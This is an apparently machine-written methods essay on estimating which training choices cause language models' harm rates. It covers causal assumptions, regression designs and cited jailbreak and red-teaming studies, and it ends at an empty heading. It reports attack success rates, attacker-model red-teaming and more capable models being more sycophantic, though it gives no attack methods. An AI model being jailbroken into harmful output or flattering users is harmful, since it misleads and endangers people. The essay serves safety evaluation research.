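# Estimating What Causes AI Models' Harm Rates: Identification Assumptions and How to Check Them

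## The causal question behind a harm rate

A harm rate is the probability that an AI model gives a harmful response, for a specified set of prompts, settings and definition of harm. To estimate this rate for a language model, a tester sends the model a batch of prompts, a judge (a person or a second model) labels each response as harmful or harmless, and the tester reports the share labelled harmful. Developers publish these estimates when they release a model, and auditors and academic researchers use them to compare models from different companies.

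Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further on how to answer people. The later stage usually includes refusal training, which trains the model to turn down dangerous requests. Throughout training, developers make choices that could raise or lower the harm rate, such as which text to leave out of pretraining. A training feature is any aspect of training that the developer could have changed.

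A developer who wants a safer model, or a regulator deciding what to require, needs to know which features affect a model's harm rate and by how much. This cannot be determined from the harm rates of existing models alone, because models that differ in one feature usually differ in several others. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare treatments, because doctors choose treatments partly based on how ill their patients are. AI researchers have begun to borrow epidemiologists' methods.

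### What the number measures

Testers often try to get a model past its safety training with specially written prompts, called jailbreaks, and report an attack success rate: the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat that share as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define the probability, a tester has to fix the rule for success, the distribution of harmful requests that the test prompts represent, and the conditions of the attack. The same treatment gives a definition of the harm rate:

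h = Pr[ s(R, X) = 1 ]

Here X is a random prompt from the stated distribution, R is the model's response to it under fixed settings, and s is the rule that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Both the prompt and the response are random, since the model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The probability h is the estimand, the quantity being estimated. The share of harmful responses in the test is only an estimate of h.

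A harm rate therefore depends on more than the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists the other factors: the procedure for drawing out harmful responses, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is supposed to be attacking, and how) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

The definition of harm needs particular care. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that a compliant answer would clearly violate the policy for one prompt and clearly would not for two. The other seven were borderline. A high success rate on those ten prompts is therefore poor evidence of harm, even if the tester runs them on many models.

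The causal question must also specify the set of prompts. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates a model's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The guidance concerns accuracy, but the distinction also applies to harm. For questions about training, the wider population usually matters more, because developers filter pretraining data to make a model safer on more than one particular list of prompts. NIST also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A harm rate of 10% could mean that one prompt in ten always produces a harmful response, or that every prompt produces one on a tenth of runs. The definition above counts one response per prompt, so it gives 10% in both cases. A tester who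 runs each prompt many times and checks whether any response is harmful is estimating a different quantity.

### Three questions about twenty models

A hypothetical auditor tests 20 language models on 1,000 prompts each. Developers filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data for 10 of the models but not for the other 10. A judge labels 600 of the 10,000 responses from the filtered models as harmful, a measured harm rate of 6%, and 1,400 of the 10,000 responses from the unfiltered models, a rate of 14%. The causal question is whether filtering caused the 8-point gap.

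The auditor could be asking any of three questions about these figures. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) sorts the tasks of data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. The descriptive question is how often the models produced harm, and the answer is 6% and 14%. The predictive question is what harm rate to expect from a twenty-first model, given that its developer filtered the data. Knowing about the filtering helps with this prediction if the model comes from the same sort of population as the first 20. The counterfactual question is what the harm rate of the unfiltered models would have been if their developers had filtered.

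A feature can predict an outcome well even if changing the feature would not change the outcome. Hernán and colleagues point out that an earlier hospital stay may help predict death among patients with heart failure, yet nobody would propose keeping patients out of hospital to reduce deaths. Similarly, models with longer safety chapters in their documentation might have lower harm rates, but adding pages to a model's chapter would not lower its harm rate.

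The two kinds of question also differ in how an analyst can check the answer. An analyst can check a prediction by setting some models aside and comparing their predicted rates with the measured ones. A counterfactual can't be checked this way, because the data never include the rate that an unfiltered model would have had with filtering, so the analyst also needs to know what causes what. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to estimate the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant deaths and holds birthweight fixed because it is associated with both. Among low-birthweight babies, those of smokers die less often than those of non-smokers, so smoking looks protective. The mistake is holding birthweight fixed when smoking itself lowers it, which the researcher can't learn from the correlations alone.

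### The effect of one change to one recipe

Researchers usually frame counterfactual questions in terms of potential outcomes. Y(1) is the harm rate a model would have if its developer filtered the pretraining data, and Y(0) is the rate it would have if the developer did not, with the rest of training the same. Both quantities exist in concept for every model, but the auditor observes only one of them.

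A comparison of groups can differ from the average of Y(1) − Y(0), as a small example in the textbook *Causal Inference* by Hernán and Robins (2024) shows. Twenty members of Zeus's family are candidates for a heart transplant. Ten would die if all of them had the operation, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero (the operation would kill six and save six). Of the 13 who actually have it, seven die (54%), and of the seven who don't, three die (43%). This 11-point gap arises because the people who had the transplant were not like the people who didn't. It can't be due to chance in a small sample, because each relative is meant to stand for a billion identical people.

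König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, adapt potential outcomes to the training of large models. A training recipe, written ψ, is everything about training that the developer controls: architecture, data, optimiser, even the random seeds. A treatment a is a change to the recipe, and y is whatever outcome is of interest. The recipe-specific effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it:

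τ(a, y; ψ) = E[ y(a) | ψ ] − E[ y(∅) | ψ ]

The symbol ∅ means leaving the recipe unchanged, and the expectation E averages over the remaining randomness in training. In the audit, ψ could be the recipe of one unfiltered model, a could be adding a filter, and y could be the harm rate. A negative τ would then mean that filtering lowers that model's average harm rate. Ideally, researchers would train many copies with and without the filter and compare the averages, but no one can afford this for the largest models, so they compare existing models instead.

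Such a comparison estimates a slightly different quantity. Pooling models with different recipes can at best give an average of τ over those recipes, and König and colleagues warn that this average need not match the effect for any one recipe. Filtering might lower one model's harm rate by 15 points and another's by 1 point, for an average of 8 (these figures are also invented). The average may be enough for a regulator thinking about the whole industry, but a developer planning the next training run wants the figure for its own recipe.

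### Identification and estimation

In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue for applying these ideas across AI development. Many engineering decisions, they argue, are interventions, from the mix of pretraining data to the choice of judge, but developers mostly assess them with non-experimental data. In such data, past policy determined which intervention was used in each case, people labelled only some of the outputs, and a judge often stood in for the user. For example, if a routing system sends hard questions to a large model and easy ones to a small model, the large model can look worse in the logs merely because it received harder questions. For safety audits, they write, the relevant question is which part of training caused the failure.

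Frauen and colleagues then split the work into identification and estimation. Identification means establishing whether the data, together with stated assumptions, could determine the effect at all, while estimation means computing it well from a limited and messy sample. Hernán and Robins define an effect as identifiable under a set of assumptions if those assumptions make the distribution of the observed data compatible with only one value of the effect.

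The two problems call for different remedies. Frauen and colleagues consider a developer who has no unbiased human labels and relies entirely on a judge model biased towards long responses. The true effect of a design change on users is then not identified. Collecting more judged examples makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes the same distinction for economics: identification problems are those that remain when the sample grows without bound, and they are often the dominant ones.

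In the invented audit, for example, if the 20,000 responses count as independent draws, the standard error of the 8-point gap is about 0.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7.2 to 8.8. With ten times as many prompts, it would be about 7.7 to 8.3. Suppose the judge tends to mark long answers as harmful and the filtered models give shorter answers. Part of the 8-point gap then comes from the difference in length, but adding prompts still narrows the interval around 8.

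*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* is a research agenda that matches methods to stages of development and lists open problems, but does not carry out an audit. Its treatment of safety includes a harder task than the one here, which is to infer from a model's behaviour what objective it has learned, when quite different objectives can produce the same outputs. An audit of filtering can estimate how a known change affects a measured rate without examining the model's inner workings. It can still follow the paper's order of work by determining whether the effect is identified before trying to estimate it.

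### From training to the recorded label

To decide whether an effect is identified, analysts usually draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one box to another means that the first directly affects the second. The audit needs six boxes: the training feature (filtering), the other training choices, the prompts, the model's response, the judge and the recorded label. Filtering, the other training choices and the prompts each have an arrow to the response. The response, the judge and the prompts each have an arrow to the recorded label, the judge because its standards decide borderline cases and the prompts because whether an answer is harmful depends on the request. The effect the auditor wants to estimate runs along a single path, from filtering through the response to the recorded label.

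The factors that lead a company to filter its data can also affect its models' harm rates in other ways. A company that worries about misuse may filter its data and also do a great deal of refusal training, in which case its models would have low harm rates even if the filter did nothing. The company's worry is then a confounder, a common cause of filtering and refusal training that opens a second route in the diagram between filtering and the label. König and colleagues name calendar time as a prominent confounder in comparisons of public models. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. This could reflect better architecture, but over the same years the training data also came to resemble the benchmark tasks more closely. In the audit, the date could confound the comparison in several ways, because later models might have had more filtering and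 more refusal training, and might also have been tested on harder prompts and scored by an updated judge.

The arrows an analyst leaves out are assumptions too. This diagram has no arrow directly from filtering to the label, which is reasonable if the judge cannot tell which model wrote a response and doubtful if it can. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) has a similar diagram for people who choose a language model and then rate its output. Its five variables are the observed context, the user's unobserved state, the chosen model, the output and the outcome. The user's state affects both the choice of model and the rating, and the model affects the rating only through its output. In the audit, the developer's unrecorded motives correspond to the user's state.

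### Five assumptions

If five assumptions hold, the 8-point gap equals the average effect of filtering, apart from sampling error. Four are standard in causal inference, and König and colleagues define them for comparisons between models. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use a similar set for data in which people choose between two responses, and question whether data collected in the usual way would satisfy those assumptions. The fifth concerns the judge and the prompts.

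*Exchangeability* is the assumption that the two groups of models would have had the same average harm rate under the same training choice. Formally, the potential outcomes Y(0) and Y(1) are independent of whether the developer filtered. The assumption fails if the developers who filtered also did more refusal training. A weaker version requires exchangeability only among models that share certain recorded characteristics, such as size and release year. An analyst who relies on it must compare filtered and unfiltered models that share those characteristics.

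*Consistency* means that the observed harm rate of a filtered model is its Y(1), and that of an unfiltered model is its Y(0). This would be true by definition if "filtering" were a single well-defined act. Hernán and Robins illustrate the problem by imagining that Zeus has a fatal heart attack if he gains 20 kilograms by exercising less, but not if he gains the same 20 kilograms by eating more. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" therefore has no definite value. Filtering can also be done in different ways. Developers may delete every page that contains a word from a list or use a trained classifier, and they may replace the deleted text or train on less. Some filters also remove more than their makers intended. Frauen and colleagues note that toxicity filters may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect. Consistency fails if "filtering" covers materially different filters among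 the 10 filtered models. Hernán and Robins leave it to experts to agree on how much detail is enough to define a treatment, and the experts can turn out to be wrong.

*Overlap*, also called positivity, requires that every relevant kind of model occurs both with and without the feature. It fails if all the large models in the audit are filtered and all the small ones are not, because then no comparison can separate the effect of filtering from that of size. Matching models on more characteristics makes exchangeability more plausible but overlap harder to satisfy, because it divides the models into more kinds. Four yes-or-no characteristics make 16 kinds, so the audit would need 32 models to have one filtered and one unfiltered model of each kind, and it has only 20.

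*No interference* is the assumption that filtering one model's training data does not change the harm rates of the other models. It fails if a developer trained its model on the outputs of another model in the audit, because the other model's filter then affects the developer's model too. The audit then has fewer independent cases than it appears to, and a model labeled "unfiltered" may still have been affected by filtering.

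*Valid measurement* means that the recorded labels give, on average, the harm rate as defined for both the filtered and the unfiltered models. Chouldechova and colleagues trace failures to two gaps, one between the test prompts and the distribution they should represent, and the other between the judge and the true rule for harm. The assumption fails if the judge mislabels responses as harmful because of their cautious style more often for one group of models than for the other. This can happen even if the same judge labels all 20 models.

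Of the five assumptions, exchangeability is usually the hardest to defend, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Suppose the auditor makes only the other four and wants to know the average harm rate across all 20 models if every developer had filtered. The rate for the 10 filtered models is 6%. The data contain no information about what the rate for the other 10 would have been with filtering, so it could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the average over all 20 is between 3% and 53%. By the same reasoning, the average if no developer had filtered is between 7% and 57%. The effect of filtering is therefore somewhere between a fall of 54 percentage points and a rise of 46.

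This is a case of partial identification, the subject of Manski's paper, in which data and assumptions determine a range rather than a single value. The extremes of the range are absurd as guesses about real models, but we rule them out using knowledge that isn't in the 20,000 labels: how models become harmful, and why 10 developers filtered and 10 did not.

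## Fitting harm rates to training features across existing models

Researchers usually compare existing models by recording how each one was trained, running the same prompts on all of them and having a judge grade the responses. They then fit a statistical model that relates the grades to the recorded training features. An analyst who makes the five assumptions can interpret a coefficient from this fit as an effect of training. Without those assumptions, the coefficient is only an association, though it may still help predict a new model's harm rate.

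### From documentation to prediction

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to 92 openly available base models, which have had no training after pretraining. It studied scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) instead of harm rates, but one of them, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The models had from 11 million to 110 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most came out between 2019 and 2024. For each one, the researchers recorded the architecture and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Where they could, they also recorded how much of that data came from web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

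For each benchmark, they fitted a regression made of decision trees, which sort the models into groups by their features and predict a score for each group. They tested the predictions on held-out models and compared the errors with those of a regression that used only the numbers of parameters and tokens. Adding the other features reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. For TruthfulQA, the average error fell from 2.75 to 2.29 percentage points.

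Models that produced more web-like text had lower TruthfulQA scores. Liu and colleagues claim only that such features help predict scores, and write that causal claims would need experiments. Release date could be a confounder if older models used more web text and were less truthful for some other reason. In a small experiment, the researchers trained models of 460 million parameters on different shares of web text. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell roughly as they had predicted, although on a second measure the model with 50% web text did slightly better than the one with 30%.

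### The regression equation

A harm grade is a yes or a no, so the natural choice is logistic regression, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. For the invented audit of 20 models, a logistic mixed-effects regression could take this form:

log[ p_ij / (1 − p_ij) ] = α + β·F_j + γ·Z_j + u_f(j) + v_j + w_i

p_ij is the probability that model j gives a harmful response to prompt i, and the left-hand side is the log odds of harm. F_j is 1 if the developer of model j filtered its pretraining data and 0 if not. Z_j is the other recorded features, such as the number of training tokens or the amount of refusal training. The last three terms are random intercepts, each assumed to come from a normal distribution with mean zero and an estimated standard deviation.

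- α is the log odds of harm for an unfiltered model with Z_j = 0, from a typical family, on a typical prompt.
- β is the difference in log odds between a filtered and an unfiltered model that have the same values of every other term.
- γ is the change in log odds that goes with one more unit of another recorded feature, with filtering and everything else held fixed.
- u_f(j) is whatever the models of one family share beyond their recorded features. A family is a developer's line of related models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.
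- v_j is what remains of the difference between model j and other models of its family with the same recorded features.
- w_i is how readily prompt i draws a harmful response from models in general.

Analysts often report e^β, the odds ratio. If we ignore the random intercepts, the audit's rates of 6% and 14% correspond to odds of 0.064 and 0.163. The odds ratio is then 0.39 and β is −0.94. The same β implies very different changes in probability on different prompts. On a prompt that draws harm from unfiltered models half the time, it implies a fall from 50% to 28%. On a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time, it implies a fall to 0.4%. To get back to a difference in harm rates, the analyst has to predict every model's response to every prompt twice, once with F = 1 and once with F = 0, and average the differences. (The β from a full fit would usually lie further from zero than −0.94, because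 averaging over very different prompts and models pulls an odds ratio towards 1.)

To estimate the effect of a training feature, the analyst has to make the model term a random intercept. A developer either filtered a model's data or did not, so F_j is the same for all 1,000 of that model's responses. If the analyst gave every model its own unrestricted coefficient (a fixed effect), those 20 coefficients would account for all the differences between models, leaving none from which to estimate β. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a study of language models that use tools, fits model fixed effects because it studies the effect of prompts. It found that the odds of a violation were 11.5 times as high under neutral prompts as under ethical ones. The fixed effects remove differences between models, so differences in training can't explain that result, but the regression also can't estimate the effect of any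 training feature. The study also had to drop three models that never did anything harmful, because logistic regression has no finite coefficient for such a model.

The family term also requires a choice, between fixed effects and random intercepts. With fixed effects, only families that contain both filtered and unfiltered models help to estimate β. Random intercepts also use comparisons between families, which is valuable when most families are either all filtered or all unfiltered, but they add the assumption that the family intercepts are unrelated to filtering. This is a form of exchangeability that is easy to overlook, and it fails if the more careful companies are the ones that filter.

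### Twenty thousand responses from twenty models

The audit has 20,000 graded responses, but each developer decided only once per model whether to filter. Grading more responses would make each model's estimated harm rate more precise, but it would not increase the number of filtered and unfiltered models.

Suppose the harm rates of the 10 models in each group have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (another invented figure). The standard error of the 8-point gap is then √(5²/10 + 5²/10), or 2.2 points. Treating the responses as independent would give only 0.4 points. The 20,000 responses provide about as much information about the effect of filtering as 700 independent ones would. Running ten times as many prompts would reduce the standard error only from 2.24 to 2.20 points.

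Even 20 may be too many. Developers filter pretraining data before training a base model, so every model that they or others later build on it inherits the same filtering decision. If those models also have similar harm rates, the relevant sample size is the number of base models.

| What the analyst counts as independent | Number | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
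| Responses | 20,000 | 0.4 | 7.2 to 8.8 |
| Models | 20 | 2.2 | 3.3 to 12.7 |
| Base models, with two audited models built on each | 10 | 3.2 | 0.7 to 15.3 |
| Base models, with five audited models built on each | 4 | 5.0 | −13.5 to 29.5 |

The last two rows are worst cases, in which models built on the same base have identical harm rates. In practice the standard error would fall between the value in the second row and the values in these two.

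There is some direct evidence that models with a common base resemble each other. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) separates variation in jailbreak rates into parts due to the data recipe, the base model and the random seed of the later training. Models from the same pretraining run were more alike in which prompts broke them than models trained with the same recipe in separate runs. Sharing a pretraining run also made models more alike when their safety data differed. An analyst who counts such models as independent evidence will therefore be overconfident.

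The remedy is to include a term for the base model or family in the regression, or to compute the uncertainty by cluster. In a cluster bootstrap, for example, the analyst repeatedly redraws whole families at random, refits the regression each time and measures how much β varies. Neither works well with few clusters. The regression in *Lumen-bench* has 174,928 observations but only 27 models. *Lumen-bench* clusters its standard errors by model and warns that its confidence intervals remain approximate.

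### Size, training data and capability

Published studies of harm mostly use the features that developers disclose, usually size and release date, and sometimes the number of training tokens. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) comes closest to the equation above. Of its 72 models, 46 have downloadable weights and a known size, and for these it regresses violation rate on size and release date, with a random intercept for family. Larger and newer models had lower rates, with standardised coefficients of −0.105 for size (95% interval −0.154 to −0.055) and −0.130 for date. The test for size has 42 degrees of freedom because the unit of analysis is the model, not the response. The paper describes these as independent effects, but the regression has no terms for training data or refusal training, and release date is a proxy for everything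 that developers changed over the period. Llama models still had high violation rates at 70 billion parameters, which the paper interprets as a sign that data and safety training matter more than size.

Among smaller models, the association with size disappears. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters from 15 families. Each model was given 70 harmful questions in 12 ways, from a plain request to elaborate attacks. The study related the results to training using Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

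The results for other features depended on the type of prompt. Models with more training tokens complied less often with plain requests (−0.49), but token count had little relationship with compliance on two of the elaborate attacks (+0.14 and +0.15). For general knowledge, measured with the exam-style benchmark MMLU, the correlation was −0.71 on plain requests and about +0.55 on the same two attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models often fail to follow an elaborate prompt and give an irrelevant answer. Consistent with this, the model families that best resisted such attacks also gave the least relevant answers. An auditor who combined both kinds of prompt into one harm rate might find a positive association with knowledge, a negative one or none, depending on the mix.

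Pooling families also hides differences between them. A 12-billion-parameter StableLM model, included for comparison, complied with 19% of plain requests, while two 1.6-billion-parameter models from the same family complied with 76% and 61%. But in the SmolLM2 family, the success rate of one of the elaborate attacks rose with model size, from 34% to 61%. The correlations don't adjust for family, and their significance tests treat the 59 models as independent.

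The most informative comparisons in this study are between two released versions of the same model, one trained on example answers and the other given a further stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In most cases, the version with the extra stage was easier to jailbreak. For MiniCPM-2B, plain requests succeeded 19% of the time without the stage and 46% with it. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as largely observational and say that undisclosed differences, even between models in the same family, limit causal claims. They still advise developers to check that this stage does not weaken refusals. This is a sensible precaution, but it would reduce harm only if the association is at least partly causal.

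*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) makes no attempt to attribute harm to training. Its models differ in size, language coverage, safety training and provider filters all at once, and the paper states that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. Even the correlation between harm and a measured behaviour, how well a model understood requests in a given language, differed in sign between groups of models. It was +0.42 among six open-weight models and −0.39 among the closed ones, although the second figure could be due to chance.

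### Pairs of models

Some studies use one language model to attack another, which produces many more observations from the same models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They measured the capability of each model by its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and defined the gap δ as the log odds of the attacker's score minus the log odds of the target's. For each target they fitted a straight line:

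log[ s / (1 − s) ] = k·δ + b

Here s is the share of harmful requests on which an attacker succeeded. The median line had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. When the attacker and target have the same score, this line predicts success on 31% of requests. When the attacker scores 50% and the target 73%, a gap of −1, it predicts 7%. Because s is the best result over several attacks with up to 25 attempts each, it is closer to a worst case than to the harm rate h, which counts one response per prompt.

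The 600 pairs contain only 29 targets. After excluding four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted, the researchers found that a target's score explained 83% of the variance in the highest attack success rate against it. They think heavier safety training explains the exceptions. They would have preferred to measure defence by the computing power used for safety training, but developers rarely disclose this, so they used MMLU-Pro as a proxy, which fails for the four excluded models.

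This is mainly a study of prediction, and its predictions are good. The curve from the Qwen2.5 family came close to the results for newer closed models from Google and OpenAI, which Panfilov and colleagues had kept out of the fit. In their conclusion, they describe the capability gap as governing success. This claim is stronger than a prediction because it suggests that a developer could make a target safer by raising its exam score without changing its safety training, and the study did not test this.

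In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2026, first released in November 2025), Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams used 11 models as both attackers and targets. They ran about 6,000 exchanges on 30 harmful tasks and kept the 4,684 in which the attacker did not refuse to take part. Three judge models scored the harm in each exchange from 1 to 5. Across attacker-target pairs, average harm correlated at 0.51 with the logarithm of the ratio of attacker size to target size.

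They then fitted a linear mixed-effects regression to find which factors were associated with harm. The attacker's family accounted for about 8.6% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained (its partial R²), the size ratio for 5.5%, the wording of the attacker's instructions for 3.3%, the target's family for 3.0% and the type of harm for 0.2%. An auditor interested in how developers trained the target would look first at the target's family, which explains little here.

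The regression has random intercepts for prompts but none for models, so it treats thousands of exchanges between the same 11 models as separate evidence about size. Four of the six attacker families contain only one model, so the data can't separate size from family for those attackers. When the researchers removed any one family, the correlation with size stayed between 0.49 and 0.56. This makes it less likely that one family produced the result, but it doesn't rule out a difference in safety training that varies with size in most families. Nathanson and colleagues call their findings correlational and say that size is a proxy for a combination of capability and training differences.

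### Successive releases

Comparing a model with its predecessor keeps the developer fixed, which removes some of the differences between companies. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, made this comparison for eight models that accept images and text, two from each of four developers. They gave the same 726 prompts to the older four and later to the newer four, and people rated how harmful the responses were. The overall shares of successful attacks were as follows.

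| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 19% | GPT-5: 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 62% | Pixtral Large: 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 39% | Qwen Omni: 34% |

These come from the paper's full table, and its text gives lower figures for some of the older models.

Ford and colleagues analysed 82,256 ratings using mixed-effects regressions with random intercepts for prompts and for the people involved. The variance was much larger for prompts (2.32) than for people (0.36). The ratings covered only 5,808 responses, about 14 ratings each, and only eight models. For prompts with images, GPT-5 had a coefficient of +1.42 relative to GPT-4o, which means about four times the odds of a successful attack. For text-only prompts, the coefficient was −0.73, or about half the odds. The overall rise of 8 points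 therefore hides an improvement on text-only prompts.

Differences between the two phases are also less certain than differences within one. Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, so a change in the models is hard to distinguish from a change in the raters. The standard error is about 0.06 for comparisons with GPT-4o within the first phase and about 0.24 for comparisons across phases. All of these figures are provisional because the fitting algorithm did not fully converge.

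The regression includes a term for each model but none for training features. The researchers could access the models only through the companies' interfaces and say they cannot attribute the changes to particular training choices. They describe how these eight releases behaved and make no claim about what caused the differences or how the next release will behave.

### Missing and substituted training records

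Fitting the equation requires a value of every feature for every model, and developers often do not publish these values. Liu and colleagues included only models with known numbers of parameters and tokens, but many of these had no published breakdown of their pretraining data. They therefore had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts with no prompt and used a classifier to sort the texts into web-like, code-like and other categories. In a validation check, the web-like share of a model's output had a correlation of 0.916 with the share of web pages in its training data. Stylistic features, such as sentence length, were less reliable.

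The TruthfulQA result relates truthfulness to how web-like a model's writing is, which is a substitute for a record of what the developer put into training. If the substitute differed from the true value only by random error, a simple linear regression on it would shrink the coefficient to about 84% of its proper size (0.916 squared). The error may not be random, though, since a model's output also depends on how well it learned from its data.

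Researchers often have to estimate training compute as well. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used published figures where possible and otherwise estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Figures could be obtained for 21 of the paper's 26 chat models. The formula gives 8.4 × 10²² operations for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. It does not depend on what the tokens contain, so it gives the same result for models trained on filtered and unfiltered data if their parameter and token counts match.

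Leaving out models with missing records avoids guessing but changes the sample. The study of robotic health attendants lost 26 of its 72 models when it analyzed model size. If companies that keep such details private also train their models differently, the results apply to a narrower population. Liu and colleagues raise the related problems that developers choose which models to make openly available and may never have released designs that performed very badly. No analysis of released models can recover those unreleased designs.

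An auditor can also mistake a missing record for a real value. Suppose that two of the 10 "unfiltered" models in the invented audit were trained on filtered data, which their developers never disclosed, and that their harm rate was 6%, like that of the other filtered models. The other eight must then average 16% for the group to average 14%. The true gap between filtered and unfiltered models would be 10 points, but the auditor would report 8.

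### Changing the models or the benchmark

With so few models, adding or removing some can change a result completely. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026, a different group from the one that studied small models) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that take actions with tools. It compared how well models recognise harmless records of agents' actions with how well they avoid carrying out harmful tasks. Across the first seven models the rank correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two abilities, but across 18 models it was +0.02.

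When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Chance would produce about the same result for two unrelated scores. The correlation in the larger sample was also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when they left out one developer at a time. For related tests with about 20 models, they calculated that a true correlation would need to be about 0.62 for them to detect it four times out of five. The invented 20-model audit would miss most effects smaller than that. The study examines correlations between scores and makes no causal claim, but a correlation between a score and a training feature is just as fragile at this sample size.

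The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and checked whether those in a group ranked the models similarly. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but among benchmarks for refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection, correlations within a group were often close to zero or negative. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole model families.

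Desai and colleagues ran a regression on refusal, reasoning and comprehension benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether a language model grades the benchmark, shared format had a coefficient of 0.526 and shared concept no longer predicted agreement. They point out that safety may have several distinct parts, so weak agreement does not prove that any benchmark is badly made. They do not estimate training effects, but their results mean that a training feature could be associated with less harm on one "safety" benchmark and more on another. An auditor who tries several benchmarks and reports one could therefore find support for either conclusion.

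In 2024, Ren and colleagues questioned what these benchmarks measure. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each chat model and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks, where higher meant safer. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, a benchmark of moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA. For sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, it was −67%, so more capable models were more sycophantic. Correlations with estimated computing power were almost the same. They concluded that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They sometimes write that capability determines a safety score, but correlations across 26 models can only show that the two go together. If TruthfulQA largely tracks capability, models with web-like output may have scored lower partly because they were less capable, even though the regression by Liu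 and colleagues included parameter and token counts.

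## Training causes left out of the regression

A regression can adjust only for training features that someone recorded. In the invented audit, the auditor knows which of the 20 models had filtered pretraining data but may not know how much refusal training each one had. If the developers who filtered also did more refusal training, the coefficient on filtering will include part of the effect of refusal training. For a linear regression, a simple formula gives the exact size of this error.

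### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose the harm rate h of model j depends on filtering, F, and on one other cause, Z:

h_j = α + τ·F_j + γ·Z_j + e_j

Here τ is the effect of filtering, γ is the effect of the other cause, and e_j is everything else, which we take to be unrelated to F and Z. An analyst with no record of Z regresses h on F alone. The slope of this short regression is the covariance of h and F divided by the variance of F. Substituting the equation for h gives:

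slope = cov(h, F) / var(F) = τ + γ·cov(Z, F) / var(F) = τ + γ·δ

The short regression's estimate therefore differs from the true effect by γ·δ. Since F is either 0 or 1, δ is the average of Z among filtered models minus its average among unfiltered ones. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call γ the impact of the omitted variable and δ its imbalance. The bias is zero if either is zero, but it does not shrink as the auditor adds models or prompts.

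In the audit, let Z be 1 for a model with extensive refusal training and 0 for any other model. Suppose 8 of the 10 filtered models had this training, compared with 2 of the 10 unfiltered ones, and the training lowers the harm rate by 10 percentage points. This gives the following invented harm rates.

| | Without extensive refusal training | With extensive refusal training | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
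| Unfiltered | 16% (8 models) | 6% (2 models) | 14% |
| Filtered | 14% (2 models) | 4% (8 models) | 6% |

The imbalance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the bias is −10 × 0.6 = −6 points. Filtering accounts for only −2 of the observed −8 points. The rows also differ by −2 points in each of the first two columns.

An auditor who obtains the refusal-training records can add Z to the regression and recover the −2. The estimate is imprecise because it relies heavily on the two filtered models without extensive refusal training and the two unfiltered models with it. If harm rates within each group have the standard deviation of 5 points assumed earlier, the 95% interval runs from about −5.3 to +1.3 points, so the auditor could no longer rule out that filtering has no effect.

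### Why logistic coefficients move

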